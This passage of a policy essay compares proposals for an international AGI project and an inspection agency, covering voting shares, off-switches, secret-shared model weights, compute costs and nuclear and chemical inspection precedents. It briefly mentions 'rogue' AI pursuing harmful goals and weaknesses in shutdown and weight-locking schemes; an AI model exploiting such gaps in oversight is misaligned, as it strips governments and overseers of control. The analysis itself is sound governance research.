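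Suppose that every share carries a vote and that the eight smaller founders hold equal stakes of 1.875 per cent. The United States and five of them would satisfy the founders' condition but have only 61.4 per cent of the votes, so they would need another 5.3 points from other countries. If no country outside the founders supported the proposal, the United States would need all eight smaller founders, and together they would have 67 per cent, just above the required 66.7.

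| Decision | Requirement | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | More than half the votes | The United States |
| Major, in the proposal's summary | Two thirds of the votes and six of nine founders | The United States, any four founders, or countries with more than a third of the votes |
| Major, in the draft treaty | Two thirds of the votes | The United States, or countries with more than a third of the votes |

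The summary's rule would therefore let any four founders block a major decision, even with only 7.5 per cent of the votes between them. The draft treaty omits this rule, which is the smaller founders' strongest protection.

The omission matters because of a gap in the voting rules. Companies may buy shares but cannot vote, and the proposal doesn't explain what happens to the votes attached to their shares. If the organisation counted only voting shares, and companies bought the whole 23 per cent on offer, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5 per cent of the vote. The same would be true before anyone had bought that 23 per cent. Under the draft treaty, the United States could then take even major decisions alone. The negotiators could easily prevent this by setting the American vote at 52 per cent or restoring the founders' condition.

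They could not so easily fix the American veto. Under both versions nothing passes without the United States, because all other countries together have only 48 per cent of the vote. Enforcement counts as a major decision, so the organisation could never penalise the United States against its will. In 1946 Baruch wanted every great power to give up its veto over punishment, whereas this design gives a single country that veto. MacAskill defends the American majority as necessary to get the United States to join, and thinks the alternative is American domination without constraints.

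### Off-switches and split weights

Votes would mean little if the United States seized the computers, so the organisation would place half of its computing power in the United States and the rest in other founding countries. The leaders of all nine founding countries would have access to off-switches in the data centres, so that the others could respond if the United States took over the project after it had built AGI.

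The proposal does not settle how many leaders would have to agree to a shutdown. If one were enough, any founder could stop the whole project over an unrelated quarrel, and a hacker would need to break into only one government's system. If six of nine had to agree, four could prevent a shutdown. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, another edition of the proposal, concedes in a footnote that the United States might reject the switches, and suggests a milder version in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. That would work as a protest, but a founder with 2 per cent of the chips could not stop the project by destroying them.

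MacAskill would also encrypt the model weights so that nobody could read them without the consent of six founders. He mentions Shamir's secret sharing, a standard method for this. The project would lock the weights with a secret number *S* and then choose random numbers *a*₁ to *a*₅ to define a curve:

*y* = *S* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + *a*₃*x*³ + *a*₄*x*⁴ + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points are enough to reconstruct it and read off *S*, which is the value of *y* where *x* is zero. With only five points, a curve of the same kind fits them for every possible value of *S*, so five founders learn nothing about it. Real systems use whole numbers that wrap round at a large prime, which makes this exact. All nine founders have equal power to unlock the weights, so six of the smaller ones could do so without the United States, although they could not win a vote without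 it.

Splitting the weights protects a stored model better than one in use. To run the model, the founders have to unlock the weights inside working chips, and a government with soldiers in the building might then be able to copy them or keep the machines running. If an AGI worked all day in an American data centre, its weights would be unlocked there the whole time. MacAskill includes the split weights only "if technically feasible", and that condition may be hard to meet for a model in constant use.

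### Would the United States agree?

The United States would get money and researchers from other countries, and a secure supply of chips and chip-making machines. The other founders could also apply pressure. For example, the Netherlands could withhold the machines that print the most advanced chips, and governments could close their markets to American AI or start a rival project. Forethought recognises that such threats seem unlikely now but expects governments to behave differently if they believe AGI is close.

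That may be true, but an American government that expected AGI soon would also have more to gain from developing it alone, and less time to negotiate. The current government rejects any global control of AI and has objected even to a UN panel that writes reports.

MacAskill calls the project only tentatively desirable and does not plan to continue this line of research. He has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal, and now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve its own software relatively slowly and that companies will make AI safe for ordinary commercial reasons. Forethought's earlier note on a single Western project concluded, with great uncertainty, that centralisation would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it concentrates power.

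### Projects that would not ban their rivals

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes that the United States, friendly democracies and leading companies form an alliance to build frontier AI. He compares it with the F-35 fighter jet programme, which the United States leads and its allies help to fund. The United States would make the decisions after informing or consulting its partners. Allies could complain or leave, but they would have no vote. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies.

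The alliance would start with a pilot project, ordering the next generation of chips in advance and training one model. If that went well, it would build a larger cluster for each new generation. Private developers could continue at first. Later, chip makers would give the alliance priority for the newest chips, and eventually they might sell them only to the alliance, which would pass its older chips on to others. Belfield points out that private projects would not be banned, but developers that cannot buy the newest chips cannot compete at the frontier. His final stage therefore comes close to a monopoly without needing a world treaty.

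Middle powers could also build their own AI without the United States or China. Adrien Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) call these countries "bridge powers" in *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published by Oxford's AI governance group. They fear that such countries will have to choose between depending on foreign AI, which the supplier could cut off, and falling behind without it. In a partnership, the countries would share computing power, researchers and the cost of preparing data. Of the 100 most-cited researchers in machine learning, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

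This project would add a competitor to the race rather than end it. Its purpose is independence, which has since come to look more urgent because Britain lost early access to Mythos 5.1 and two Anthropic models were shut down for 18 days. But the independence would be incomplete because the partnership would depend on chips from American companies. Abecassis and colleagues argue that an emphasis on reliable AI would attract researchers and encourage other developers to improve. That might happen, but a government paying billions to keep up would face some of the same pressure to cut corners as a company.

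Bengio (2023), in *AI and Catastrophic Risk*, proposes several public laboratories with the narrower purpose of developing AI to defend people against "rogue" AI, meaning systems that pursue harmful goals, whether or not anyone intended them to. A group of democratic governments would provide most of the money, but the laboratories would be independent non-profits whose rules would forbid them to seek military or economic dominance. A joint organisation would coordinate them, set safety standards and perhaps pool their computers.

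Bengio prefers several laboratories because one could fail, or its host country could stop being a democracy. If one accidentally produced a dangerous AI, the others would have systems of similar strength to oppose it. For the same reason, they would share discoveries with one another but keep many secret from the public. Sharing reduces the protection somewhat, since laboratories that use the same methods may make the same mistakes. The design still addresses the possibility of the international laboratory itself going wrong more directly than MAGIC does (see "The danger of losing control of AI").

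| Design | May others build frontier AI? | Who makes the decisions |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | No | Member states, under rules still to be written |
| Intelsat for AGI | Above 10²⁷ FLOP, only with approval | The United States on most matters, with more agreement for major ones |
| Belfield's alliance | Yes at first, but later perhaps without the newest chips | The United States, after consulting allies |
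| The Oxford blueprint | Yes | The middle powers that join |
| Bengio's laboratories | Yes, under regulation | Independent laboratories, with a joint coordinating body |

### Could states afford it?

Computing power for AI is very unevenly distributed. The United States controls about three quarters of the computing power of the world's leading AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent, according to the UN scientific panel's preliminary report, as described in The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel warns the window to govern* (2026). Figures in the Oxford blueprint, from October 2025, put the United States at the equivalent of 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, China at 231,000 and the other six G7 countries together at 79,000. The EU plans five large sites with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. These would multiply the middle powers' capacity several times, though other countries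 are building as well.

| Projected cost | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest training run | $0.5 billion | $1.1 billion | $2.8 billion | $6.6 billion |
| Largest cluster of chips | $3 billion | $5.7 billion | $10.8 billion | $20.6 billion |

Abecassis and colleagues made these projections by extending past trends, and they warn that the underlying figures are unreliable. The costs could be much higher. The blueprint cites Amodei's expectation that training runs would cost $5 billion to $10 billion in 2026, several times its own projection for that year. Developers must also pay for the many experiments and failed attempts that come before each successful run.

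States have limited experience of sharing costs on this scale. CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, spends a little over a billion Swiss francs a year, so the projected cluster for 2028 would cost more than ten years of its budget. It would cost between two and three years of the European Space Agency's budget, which was nearly €8 billion in 2025. The IAEA's regular budget is only a little over €400 million a year. A group of rich countries could therefore pay for one large cluster if they funded it like a space programme, but an agency with the income of a typical inspectorate could not.

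Keeping up with the largest companies would be harder. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta plan combined capital spending of up to about $740 billion in 2026, the sum of figures Fortune reported in October. An international developer would not have to match that, because much of it pays for serving customers and some has nothing to do with AI. But the companies earn money from the same machines they use for research and can replace them quickly, while governments would have to approve the cost of new machines every year or two.

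Belfield thinks the cost of advanced AI will eventually favour cooperation. He estimated in 2024 that a training run of 10²⁹ FLOP might be possible by 2030, with tens of millions of H100-equivalent chips, five gigawatts of electricity and hundreds of billions of dollars of investment. He compares this investment with the F-35 programme, whose initial research and development he puts at $400 billion. His figure is closer to the usual estimate for developing the aircraft and buying the whole fleet. Governments spread that spending over decades, whereas an AI cluster might need replacing after a few years.

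If Intelsat for AGI built a cluster costing $206 billion, ten times the blueprint's projection for 2028, the United States would pay $107 billion for its 52 per cent share, and the other eight founders would together pay $31 billion for their 15 per cent. Later buyers would have to pay $47 billion, and somebody would have to cover the $21 billion of shares reserved for countries in good standing. The eight founders could probably afford their part, but they would get only a small minority of the votes, and the United States could run the project from day to day without them.

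An effective ban on competing projects would reduce the computing an international project needs, because it would need only enough for its own research. MAGIC could start with models less advanced than those companies had already built. This saving depends on persuading or forcing the companies to stop. Belfield expects that nationalising them at market value would cost trillions of dollars, and that seizing them without payment would meet strong legal and political opposition. The non-exclusive projects avoid that cost but have to keep spending to keep up with the most advanced models.

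### The Enterprise and the satellites

The 1946 plan for atomic energy collapsed before any international body could run the dangerous work. The law of the sea provides a better test because states did create an international operator, at least on paper. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea declared the minerals of the deep seabed, which lies beyond any country's jurisdiction, to be the common heritage of mankind. It set up the International Seabed Authority to manage them and gave the Authority its own mining arm, the Enterprise.

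The Enterprise would have worked alongside private miners. A company that wanted a site had to propose an area large enough for two mines, and the Authority would reserve half for the Enterprise or for developing countries. If the Enterprise could not buy mining technology on the open market, contractors would have to supply theirs on fair commercial terms. Member states would finance its first mine, half with interest-free loans and half by guaranteeing its debts.

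The United States refused to sign, and most other industrial countries also stayed out. In 1994, shortly before the Convention took effect, governments agreed to rewrite these terms. They removed the duties to finance a mine and hand over technology, and required the Enterprise to start through joint ventures. The Authority's secretariat would do the Enterprise's work until the Enterprise could operate independently. By the end of 2025, the Enterprise had mined nothing, and the United States had still not joined. That April, Trump had ordered his officials to speed up permits for seabed mining under American law, including in international waters.

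Private companies had not begun commercial mining of the international seabed by then either. For years metal prices gave them little reason to, and the Authority had not finished its rules. The Enterprise's failure to mine is therefore weak evidence about whether an international body can run an industrial operation. The 1994 changes, which took away the Enterprise's guaranteed money and technology before it had tried to mine, are much stronger evidence about what rich states will give such a body. An international AI developer would need both money and technology, and its technology would be more valuable and more secret than that used for seabed mining.

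Intelsat shows that an international operator can work. It launched its first satellite in 1965, within a year of its founding, and carried telephone calls and television between continents for decades. But the United States wanted it to succeed, supplied much of the technology and held most of the shares. The Soviet Union stayed out and founded a rival, Intersputnik, in 1971. In 1984 President Reagan decided that the national interest required private satellite systems to compete with Intelsat, and in 2001 the organisation became a private company. Members could tolerate a rival and the change in American policy because satellites were never as dangerous as AGI might be, but an exclusive AI project could not survive either.

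MacAskill's American majority copies the feature that helped Intelsat start, but it also makes joint ownership less likely to prevent domination. A more equal project would guard against domination better, but it would probably have to do without the United States, which has most of the world's AI computing power. Rendall and colleagues think that joint safety research might succeed even if plans for an agency or a monopoly fail, because it would help whichever developer reached superintelligence first. States could fund that research without giving up their own projects, and an agency could take part without owning a frontier data centre.

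## The right to inspect

An exclusive project, or a milder agreement such as a limit on the size of training runs, would work only if somebody could find out who else was training frontier models. A trusted cluster can check only the records it receives, so inspectors would still have to visit data centres to count the chips, install monitoring devices and look for rooms that are not on the building plan.

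A right to inspect defines which places inspectors may enter, how much notice they must give, what tools they may use, and who sees their findings. Three international bodies have set these terms very differently. The IAEA has basic rights in nearly every country and wider ones in countries that have accepted an "additional protocol". The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks compliance with a ban in force since 1997, and can carry out a "challenge inspection" when one member accuses another of breaking it. The UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) disarmed Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, on terms Iraq had to accept because it had lost.

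| | IAEA, basic agreement | IAEA, additional protocol | OPCW challenge inspection | UNSCOM in Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | Declared nuclear sites | Also mines, other buildings at nuclear sites and some places elsewhere | Any place in a member state that the accuser names | Anywhere |
| Notice | Usually a day to a week | 24 hours, or 2 hours during a visit to the same site | 12 hours before arrival in the country | None |
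| Tools | Measurements, samples, cameras, seals | Also swabs for traces of undeclared work | Samples, records and interviews, within limits the host can negotiate | Also helicopters, surveillance aircraft and the removal of documents |
| Who sees the findings | The agency's staff and board | The same | The governments involved and the OPCW's Executive Council | The Security Council, through staff on loan from governments |

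One weak part can make a right to inspect ineffective. In AI, a right to enter any building at an hour's notice is of little use if inspectors may not look at a screen. States also choose how much inspection to accept. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) reports that 191 states had safeguards agreements in force, but only 144 of them had an additional protocol, so inspectors had narrower rights in the other 47.

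### In a data centre and in a laboratory

In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, wants AI inspectors to know where the biggest data centres are, make sure that chips are not going missing and that nobody is carrying out model weights on a memory stick, and audit the AI systems trained or used there.

Nuclear inspectors have a standard way of looking for missing material. They take the stock at the last count, add what has arrived, subtract what has left, and compare the result with what is there. This would suit chips well, because they are easier to account for than uranium powder, which sticks to pipes and can only be measured approximately. Suppose a data centre had 90,000 chips last year, received 15,000 and scrapped 3,000. It should now have 102,000. If inspectors find only 100,000, the operator has to explain where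 the other 2,000 went. That many chips could perform the 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP training run from the first section in about 450 days. Inspectors wouldn't need to count every chip. If they looked for 200 picked at random from the operator's list of 102,000, they would have a 98 per cent chance of finding at least one missing.

Inspectors would also compare the cabling with the declared layout, read the power meters and check that nobody had opened the cabinets they had sealed on their last visit.

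A laboratory is harder to inspect because it is mostly an office, and its chips may be in another country. The evidence is in code, messages, experiment schedules and employees' memories. Inspectors would want records of past incidents, the names of everyone able to copy the weights, and a list of every model in internal use, including unreleased ones. Switching off a safety feature because it was slowing down the automation of AI research might take seconds and change nothing visible in the building. Brundage doubts that inspectors could always tell whether a company had done this.

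In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to judge countries' nuclear programmes and looked for an AI counterpart to each. Many of the tools depend on measuring nuclear material, but she discusses three that do not rely on radiation detectors and rates how feasible an AI version of each would be.

| IAEA tool | AI version | Feasibility |
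|---|---|---|
| Database of news, papers, company announcements and other public material | A public database on models, chip shipments and incidents | High, because researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary reports on trade and research | Developers publish more about their computing use, tests and incidents | Medium, because it depends on companies' goodwill |
| Itemised list of all nuclear material at a site | Confidential list of all hardware in a data centre | Low, because no international body can demand one |

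The database would take little work to maintain. The IAEA's own version collects new material twice a day, and each analyst spends between five minutes and an hour a day correcting it. But Krawec rates measures by whether people could start them soon, and the resulting order is nearly the reverse of how well they would catch a cheater. A state that is hiding a training run will not announce it in the press or volunteer a report. A hardware list is technically simple to make and gets a low rating for a political reason, which is an argument for giving an agency the right to demand one.

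She also recommends copying the IAEA's practice of comparing what a state declares with what inspectors measure and what outsiders report. A public database would be much more useful to an agency that also received declarations, because the agency could use it to detect false ones.

### How the IAEA covers the world

The IAEA checks nuclear programmes with slightly fewer than 300 inspectors, about as many as the consultants of 1946 expected a single uranium plant to need. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, told the Security Council in October 2026 that inspectors had spent more than 14,000 days in the field the year before, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. That is an average of about ten days per facility. Grossi also said that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states.

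*The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (IAEA, 2025) allocates €171.4 million of the IAEA's €442.1 million regular budget for 2026 to nuclear verification. That is about €12,000 for each day an inspector spends in the field, including laboratories and analysis. At that rate, keeping two inspectors permanently at each of the world's ten largest AI data centres would cost about €89 million a year. Doing the same at the hundred largest would cost about €890 million, twice the IAEA's regular budget. Brundage thinks that tracking the top ten may be very feasible but that tracking the top hundred would be much harder.

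Inspecting each of a hundred data centres for ten days a year would cost only €12 million, but an operator could start and finish a 90-day training run between visits. The IAEA can tolerate gaps between inspections because building a bomb is slow. It estimates how long each possible route to a weapon would take a country, and inspects most intensively where the estimate is two years or less. Between visits it relies on cameras, seals and instruments that send data to Vienna. These helped it keep track of material in Ukraine when the war made sites hard to reach. AI inspectors would need such equipment even more.

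The agency's income is not secure enough for its inspectors' work. Members refused to raise the budget for inflation, which cut €51 million from the proposal for 2026 and 2027. The EU complained that members had still not paid €124.2 million, nearly a third of what they owed for 2025. An AI agency funded the same way could lose inspectors because a government it was inspecting paid late.

The IAEA owns laboratories at Seibersdorf in Austria, which analyse the samples that inspectors collect. It also uses a network of 26 qualified laboratories, including some in the United States, Russia and China, and regularly has them analyse the same material to see whether their results agree. An AI agency could similarly run some model tests on its own machines and ask institutes in rival countries to repeat them. This would work less well for training records, which contain far more secrets than a swab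 with traces of uranium.

The agency also owns a reserve of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan. According to the IAEA, this is enough to power a large city for three years, and donors paid $150 million for it. A country can buy from the reserve if exceptional circumstances cut off its normal supply, as long as the country has a full inspection agreement and no open dispute before the board. The reserve began operating in 2019, and The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel* reported that nobody had yet asked for fuel from it.

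The uranium reserve is a very small remnant of the international ownership proposed in 1946. It gives countries one less reason to enrich uranium themselves, but does not stop them from doing so. An AI agency could likewise keep some computing power for countries whose supplier cuts them off, on condition that they admit inspectors. The offer would attract few countries if they could nearly always buy computing power on the market. The agency would also have to replace its chips every few years, whereas stored uranium stays usable for much longer.

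### Countries that refused

When a government's information does not settle a question, the IAEA can ask for a "special inspection" of places it does not usually inspect. It has done so only twice. In 1992, Romania's new government invited inspectors to reveal what the previous regime had done. In February 1993, the agency asked North Korea for access to two sites, and North Korea refused.

Inspection worked at first in North Korea. Samples showed that the country had separated plutonium more often than it had declared, and American satellite images pointed to two places where it might be hiding the waste. Within weeks of the IAEA's request to inspect them, North Korea announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A 1994 deal with the United States froze its known plutonium plants for eight years while inspectors monitored them. When the deal collapsed, North Korea expelled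 the inspectors. It tested a bomb in 2006, and no IAEA inspector has worked there since 2009.

An Israeli air strike destroyed a building in Syria's eastern desert in September 2007. Syria let the IAEA visit the site once, in June 2008, and then refused to let it return. The agency never requested a special inspection. In 2011 it concluded that the building had very likely been a reactor, and its board reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action. Inspectors made more headway only after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. *UN nuclear watchdog highlights Iran, Syria and Ukraine as key global tests* (Global Issues, 2025) mentions their renewed efforts there.

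The IAEA knew much more about Iran. In June 2025 it estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. On 12 June its board found Iran in breach of its obligations for failing to explain uranium traces that inspectors had detected at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear plants the next day, and the United States soon joined in. By the end of the month, the IAEA had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

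Some inspectors returned later that year, but not to the bombed enrichment plants, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. In its report of 13 November 2026, the IAEA said it could not conclude that Iran had kept its declared material out of weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Inspectors had visited the Bushehr power station in September but no other facility. They were also unsure of the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan. Weiss (2026), in *IAEA unable to verify Iran’s uranium stockpile after losing access*, recounts that Iran declared the plant one day before inspectors were due to visit it, and that the bombing began on the day of the planned visit.

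The IAEA's board was slow to report Iran's breach to the Security Council, although the agency's Statute obliges it to report breaches. It let five meetings pass, hoping that Iran would cooperate, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It reported Iran on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to 3 with 8 abstentions. Murphy (2026), in *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, wrote that the Council was unlikely to act because Russia and China could veto any measure. Eight days after the board's vote, the two countries vetoed an American draft to extend UN monitoring of sanctions on Iran (see "The power to punish").

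Iran also accused the agency of helping Israel and the United States attack the country, a charge Grossi "vigorously" rejected, according to *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (Massoud, 2025). Even if the charge is false, other governments will have noticed that Iran admitted inspectors and its enemies bombed the inspected sites anyway. A government with a secret AI project might decide that it is safer to refuse inspectors.

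### The challenge inspection that nobody requests

The OPCW has done its routine work well. Its inspectors verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical weapons, finishing in 2023. They also normally visit more than 200 private chemical plants a year, so companies with trade secrets can tolerate international inspectors.

The strongest power of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons is the challenge inspection. Any member can demand one anywhere in another member's territory, and the Executive Council can stop it only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) emphasises the 12 hours' notice, but the host has up to 108 hours after the team lands to let inspectors inside the site's perimeter, which in an AI inspection would be plenty of time to delete files. The host may also cover sensitive equipment.

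No member has ever requested a challenge inspection. An accuser may have to reveal its intelligence sources, looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing, and can expect an accusation in return. The longer governments go without using the power, the more hostile it would seem to use it. The IAEA's special inspections have the same problem. An AI agency could largely avoid it by choosing most sites at random, since a visit would then imply no suspicion. It would still need to follow up tips, but it could mix those visits in with the random ones.

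Syria joined the OPCW in 2013, under threat of an American attack, after sarin gas had killed hundreds of people near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries removed and destroyed under OPCW supervision. But inspectors kept finding gaps in the declaration, and the chemical attacks continued. Investigators from the OPCW and the UN jointly identified those responsible for several attacks until Russia vetoed the renewal of their mandate in 2017. The following year, OPCW members voted 82 to 24 to let the organisation identify those responsible itself. Its investigators later blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks, including the one on Douma in April 2018 that killed 43 people.

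States therefore gave an inspectorate a new standing power by majority vote, over the objection of a permanent member of the Security Council. Few precedents are as encouraging for an AI agency. But the finding on Douma took almost five years. In 2021 the members suspended some of Syria's rights in the organisation, while Russia protected it from stronger action in the Security Council. Wasil adds that the OPCW had not opened an official investigation into American allegations that Russia used chemical weapons in Ukraine.

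### Iraq: the strongest powers

Before 1991 the IAEA regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear sites and found nothing wrong, while Iraq secretly pursued a bomb, partly in other buildings at a research centre the inspectors visited. This failure led to the additional protocol. It is also a reason to let an AI agency visit data centres that are not on a government's list.

UNSCOM, working with an IAEA team on nuclear matters, could go anywhere in Iraq without notice. In September 1991 inspectors in Baghdad found documents on Iraq's nuclear bomb design. When they refused to hand the documents back, Iraqi soldiers held them in a car park for four days. Over seven years UNSCOM supervised the destruction of 48 long-range missiles, more than 38,000 chemical munitions and 690 tonnes of chemical warfare agents. The inspectors eliminated more of these weapons than the 1991 bombing had.

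The inspectors also uncovered a biological weapons programme that Iraq had denied. Foreign suppliers' records showed that Iraq had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals needed. Iraq admitted to the programme in July 1995, and revealed much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected in August. Chip makers' sales records could likewise show AI inspectors that a country had bought more chips than it declared.

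Iraq hid documents and moved equipment, so UNSCOM accepted more and more help from national intelligence services, including devices for listening to Iraqi radio traffic. Most of its experts were on loan from governments, which paid their salaries. In early 1999 American newspapers reported that the United States had exploited its role in UNSCOM for its own spying. According to the Washington Post, American agencies had hidden eavesdropping equipment in UNSCOM's remote camera system without telling the commission, and used it to listen to the Iraqi military.

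By then the inspectors had left, shortly before four days of American and British bombing in December 1998. UNSCOM never went back, and Iraq kept its successor out until November 2002. Governments had lent UNSCOM its inspectors, so the successor hired its own as UN staff to keep them from answering to governments. Iraq had obstructed inspections from the start, so the espionage was not the only reason for the breakdown, but it did confirm one of Iraq's main complaints.

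AI inspectors would be at least as useful to a spy. They would want to fit devices to a data centre's cables, where an eavesdropper would also want to put them. The network taps described earlier guard against this by letting the developer check everything the taps send out. An AI agency should insist on a similar feature, and on employing its own inspectors, before it accepts equipment from a member state.

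### Openness and security

The American political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman gave a general account of this problem in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020). A rival needs to see enough to be sure that the other side is keeping its promise, but what it sees may also help it attack or reveal that the other side is weak. If the inspection needed to reassure one government would endanger the other, the two will prefer an arms race to an agreement, even though an agreement would save both the cost of arming. Coe and Vaynman find that this trade-off undermined arms control in Iraq after 1991, among the great powers between the world wars, and during the Cold War.

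The inequality from the argument since 1946 shows how enforcement affects the trade-off between detection and secrecy. If a state gains 10 from cheating and loses 40 when anyone acts on a detected violation, the chance of detection must be above 0.25 divided by the chance of action to deter cheating. Suppose that each increase of 0.1 in the chance of detection exposes secrets, at a loss of 1 to the inspected state, and that the agreement is worth 6 to that state. Suppose also that confidential technical checks halve the exposure. These numbers are again only illustrative.

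| Chance that anyone acts | Detection needed | Cost in secrets, ordinary inspection | Cost with confidential checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.42 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 8.3 | 4.2 |
| 0.2 | More than 1 | No agreement can deter | No agreement can deter |

In the second row, the state refuses ordinary inspection, which would harm it more than the agreement would help, but it can accept confidential checks. The table also shows that weak enforcement makes inspection harder to agree on. If cheaters will probably escape punishment, inspectors have to be nearly certain of catching them, so they need to see more.

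AI changes the trade-off in two ways. Large data centres are visible from space, so inspecting one reveals little about its location, unlike inspecting a hidden missile. But inspecting AI systems carries a risk of theft that inspecting missiles does not, because an inspector who copies a model's weights has the model.

The usual reply to Coe and Vaynman is that inspectors can check something without learning everything about it. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles let American inspectors X-ray large containers leaving a Soviet factory, so they could look for a banned missile without entering the factory. Trusted clusters and taps would apply the same idea to AI, and Baker and colleagues think these tools could eventually make rules on AI verifiable without exposing much.

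The reply is convincing for declared data centres but much less convincing for hidden ones. Inspectors searching for a hidden data centre will want to enter military bases, where states have most to hide. Tracking chips from the factory would reduce the need for such searches, because inspectors would have to search only when chips were unaccounted for. Without chip tracking, Coe and Vaynman's objection still holds for hidden data centres, about which a rival most needs reassurance.

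### When nobody acts on the findings

Inspection is useful even without punishment for violations, mainly because most countries follow the rules. The IAEA's yearly conclusions give the neighbours of those 179 states less reason to start their own weapons programmes. If two governments each feared that the other was secretly training a banned model, inspectors who could show that neither was doing so would remove a reason to race. Brundage similarly argues that audits would assure each AI developer that its rivals were at least meeting basic safety standards.

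But governments have to be willing to believe the inspectors. In March 2003 the IAEA told the Security Council that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. American investigators later established that Iraq had ended that programme and destroyed its remaining chemical stockpile in 1991. UNSCOM and its partners had disarmed Iraq more thoroughly than most governments thought.

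Inspectors can also slow down states that break the rules. North Korea could not use its frozen plants while inspectors were watching, and Iraq had to hide its work in ways that made it slower and more expensive. Inspectors' evidence can also persuade states to act later or in another way. After the IAEA exposed Iran's secret work in the 2000s, UN sanctions led to negotiations and to the 2015 agreement, under which Iran would have needed about a year to make enough material for a bomb. The United States left that agreement in 2018. Brundage thinks that keeping it might have prevented the 2025 war, but he concludes that good inspectors cannot settle what to do about a government that refuses to follow the rules.

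For AI, the delay between a finding and a response may matter most. The IAEA's board took 454 days to report Iran after finding it in breach, long enough for five consecutive 90-day training runs. Brundage warns that some dangerous changes to an AI system might take only hours or minutes. An AI agency's inspectors should therefore be able to report their findings to every member state within days, without waiting for a board vote. That power would not force anyone to act, and governments would probably accept it more readily than fines or an off-switch.

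## The power to punish

Even if inspectors can report a violation to every member state within days, somebody still has to respond. A response can have four steps. First, somebody declares that a state has broken the rules. Second, the agency or its members withdraw benefits from that state, such as technical help or a vote. Third, somebody imposes a further penalty, such as a fine or a trade ban. Fourth, in the worst case, somebody uses force. Most international bodies can take the first step and part of the second, and depend on governments for the rest.

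| Step | Who can take it today | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Declaring a breach | A treaty's governing body, or an international court if both states accept it | Slow votes, or refusal to go to court |
| Withdrawing benefits | The treaty body, if the treaty allows it, and the other parties after a serious breach | The offender may not need the benefits |
| Imposing penalties | The UN Security Council on any state, and individual states or the EU on trade they control | The veto, and the cost to whoever stops trading |
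| Using force | States that the Security Council authorises, or states defending themselves against an armed attack | The veto, and the fact that training a forbidden model is not an armed attack |

Withdrawing benefits is the mildest response and often has little effect. In 2007 the IAEA's board cut back 22 of the agency's 55 aid projects involving Iran, but Iran kept enriching uranium. An AI agency would have even less to withdraw unless it controlled something its members wanted, such as reserve computing power or a share in a joint project, which is one more reason for it to own some compute.

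*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents the nuclear system as a model of collective enforcement, in which the IAEA reports a breach, the Security Council responds, and no state acts alone. States have nonetheless acted on their own. Israel, for example, bombed Iran 15 months before the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Council.

### The Security Council and its missing army

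Chapter VII of the UN Charter gives the Security Council stronger powers of enforcement than any other international body has. The Council must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, but no one needs to have broken a treaty. It can then order every UN member to cut off trade with a country, along with "postal, telegraphic, radio, and other means of communication". That wording is from 1945, but it would cover the network cables of a data centre. If such measures are not enough, the Council can authorise a blockade or an attack.

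The Council has interpreted "threat to the peace" broadly. In 2014 it applied the phrase to the Ebola epidemic in West Africa, so it could probably apply it to an out-of-control AI system. But its mandate does not cover everything an AI agency might regulate. A former OECD official complained in IPS Journal that this mandate kept the Council's meeting on AI in September 2026 from discussing jobs, inequality and other social harms.

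A Security Council decision needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. A member that is party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but not when the vote is on enforcement. The United States and China can therefore each block any action against themselves. Baruch saw this problem in 1946, and the Charter still has the same rule.

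Diplomats have found one partial way round the veto. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any of the main parties could complain to the Council of a serious breach. The old UN sanctions would then return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany complained in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Penalties under an AI treaty could likewise start automatically unless the Council voted to stop them.

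The device has limits, though. The sanctions are back in law, but Russia and China, two of Iran's most important partners, called their return invalid and in September 2026 vetoed the American draft to extend UN monitoring of them. The permanent members would also have to agree to the arrangement in advance, as they did for Iran, and they are unlikely to accept one that applies to themselves.

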